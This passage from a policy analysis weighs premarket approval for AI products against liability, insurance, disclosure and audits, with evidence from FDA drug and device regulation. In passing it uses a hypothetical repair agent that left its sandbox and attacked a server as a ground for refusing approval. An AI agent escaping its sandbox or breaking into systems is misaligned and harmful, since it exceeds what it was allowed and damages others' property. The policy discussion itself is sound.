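Delay can also do great harm when a product is unusually valuable. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europe, and for high blood pressure only in 1978. The post cites estimates that delays to such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that speeding up vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The vaccines still went through large trials, so that case supports speeding up review more than abolishing it.

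On this evidence, requiring approval for every AI product would probably do more harm than good. Many products can do only limited harm, and the drug and device studies suggest that heavy requirements would keep many useful ones off the market. For the few models that could cause a catastrophe, whether approval is worthwhile depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which nobody can estimate well. Supporters of approval have to argue that the possible loss is large enough to justify a few months' delay anyway, and opponents have to argue that the tests are too poor to prevent a catastrophe.

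### Incumbents and new competitors

The objection that approval favours incumbents has good support. A review that costs $20 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. As this would predict, Rogers finds that after devices moved from Class III to Class II, submissions rose by about 850 percent among the companies with the least regulatory experience and by about 50 percent among those with the most.

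The objection that premarket approval would reduce competition is stronger for products than for frontier models. Training a frontier model already costs so much that few companies can compete, so a review would change little. It could do far more damage to competition among the thousands of small companies that build products on those models. A law could reduce the burden by exempting low-risk products, lowering fees for small firms, and letting them rely on the approval of the underlying model.

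Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works better when a few large firms dominate an industry, because a regulator can observe them more easily. An approval regime that drove out small firms would make the regulator's work easier but leave customers with less choice.

Approval may also help some new companies. Its defenders argue that buyers who can't judge a product are more willing to buy it from an unknown firm if a regulator has examined it. Rogers tests whether approval helps or hurts new firms, and finds that for established devices the costs to them clearly exceeded this benefit.

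### Capture and political favour

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. The AI Now Institute sees this danger at the FDA, where companies' fees pay for reviews and officials must regularly present their budgets to those companies. It also describes the movement of staff between the agency and industry as a persistent problem. Capture could be worse in AI because the field has only a handful of major developers and few experts who have never worked for them.

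A government could also use its veto against companies it dislikes. The Fable 5 suspension shows that this worry can arise without an approval law. But a permanent veto over every major release would give officials many more opportunities to target companies, and would give companies a stronger reason to seek officials' favour.

### Freedom of speech

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring drug-style approval for tools that generate speech looks like a prior restraint, meaning an order that blocks speech before anyone hears it. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, but they have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

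If the courts did protect the release of a model as speech, the burden of proof would be a legal problem for premarket approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove a film unprotected and must go to court quickly. Premarket approval instead keeps a product off the market until its sponsor proves that it qualifies for approval.

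An approval law would be easier to defend against free speech objections if it judged what systems do. An agent that breaks into a server is not expressing an opinion, so refusing to approve the repair agent because it left its sandbox would pose little risk to free speech. Refusing a chatbot because it gives offensive answers would be very hard to defend. Instructions for making weapons are a difficult case in between. The AI Now Institute suggests that it may be safer to regulate the sale of a product than its marketing, though this would not help much with weights that a developer gives away.

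### Foreign competitors

If one country requires approval, developers may move laboratories and data centres to another. Carpenter and Ezell take this risk seriously and think common minimum rules would matter more for AI than for medicines, because harm from a model can spread across borders. But they point out that drug regulation didn't become a race to the bottom. Europe long had weaker rules than the United States, then moved towards the American standard.

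A foreign company would need the same approval to sell in the United States, so the rule need not put American companies at a disadvantage at home. They could fall behind abroad if the law also stopped them from exporting unapproved models. An American regulator also cannot keep a foreign attacker from using an unapproved model, so a hospital might have to defend itself against one while a better defensive product waited for approval. Early access for verified defenders would reduce this problem, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* supports such access even though it opposes premarket approval.

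### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can give companies a reason to make products safer even without a review. Rogers attributes much of the improvement in Class I devices to this incentive. When the devices left Class II, their makers could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA requirements. Large firms, which had more money to lose, improved safety more than small ones. Makers had already lost this defence by the time of another reclassification in 2015, and dropping the review then produced no such improvement.

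Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A start-up with $50 million in assets could pay at most 5 percent of a $1 billion loss. Victims also have to show which system caused the harm, and the AI Now Institute considers this a significant barrier in AI.

Approval can weaken liability if lawmakers are careless. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval of a medical device blocks many claims under state law. An AI law should include a provision that approval does not protect a sponsor from lawsuits. Otherwise, the sponsor would have less reason to look for dangers that the regulator missed.

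Compulsory insurance would help with small companies. Rogers suggests requiring it for companies with assets below a certain level, so that insurers charge more for dangerous products and demand precautions. This could work for the repair agent once it has a record of failures. But an insurer would find it as hard to price the risk of an AI catastrophe as a regulator would to judge it, and would probably exclude catastrophes from the policy. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with hurricanes, for which whole industries work on modelling the total damage.

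The two systems could support each other. An approval dossier would give insurers better information, and their claims records would show the regulator which products cause losses after release.

### Disclosure and audits without a veto

Disclosure is less burdensome than approval. The AI Now Institute thinks that FDA-style documentation alone would be a large improvement, because it would make companies examine their own practices and give investigators records to use. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, thought in *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) that notifying a regulator before release could suit AI of limited risk. It also recommended the FDA's database of adverse incidents as a model, but warned that notification might discourage development and that unclear rules could produce too many reports.

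These measures can replace approval when the buyer bears the risk and can understand the information. A bank that reads about the repair agent's failure rate can decide not to buy it, but the owner of a server that the agent attacks has no say in the purchase.

Audits make a developer's disclosures more believable unless the developer controls the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Even if no one could block a model's release, publishing a bad report would warn customers, and lawyers could use it as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Combined with strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not careless, a public audit might deter a solvent company almost as well as refusing approval would. It would deter much less if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.
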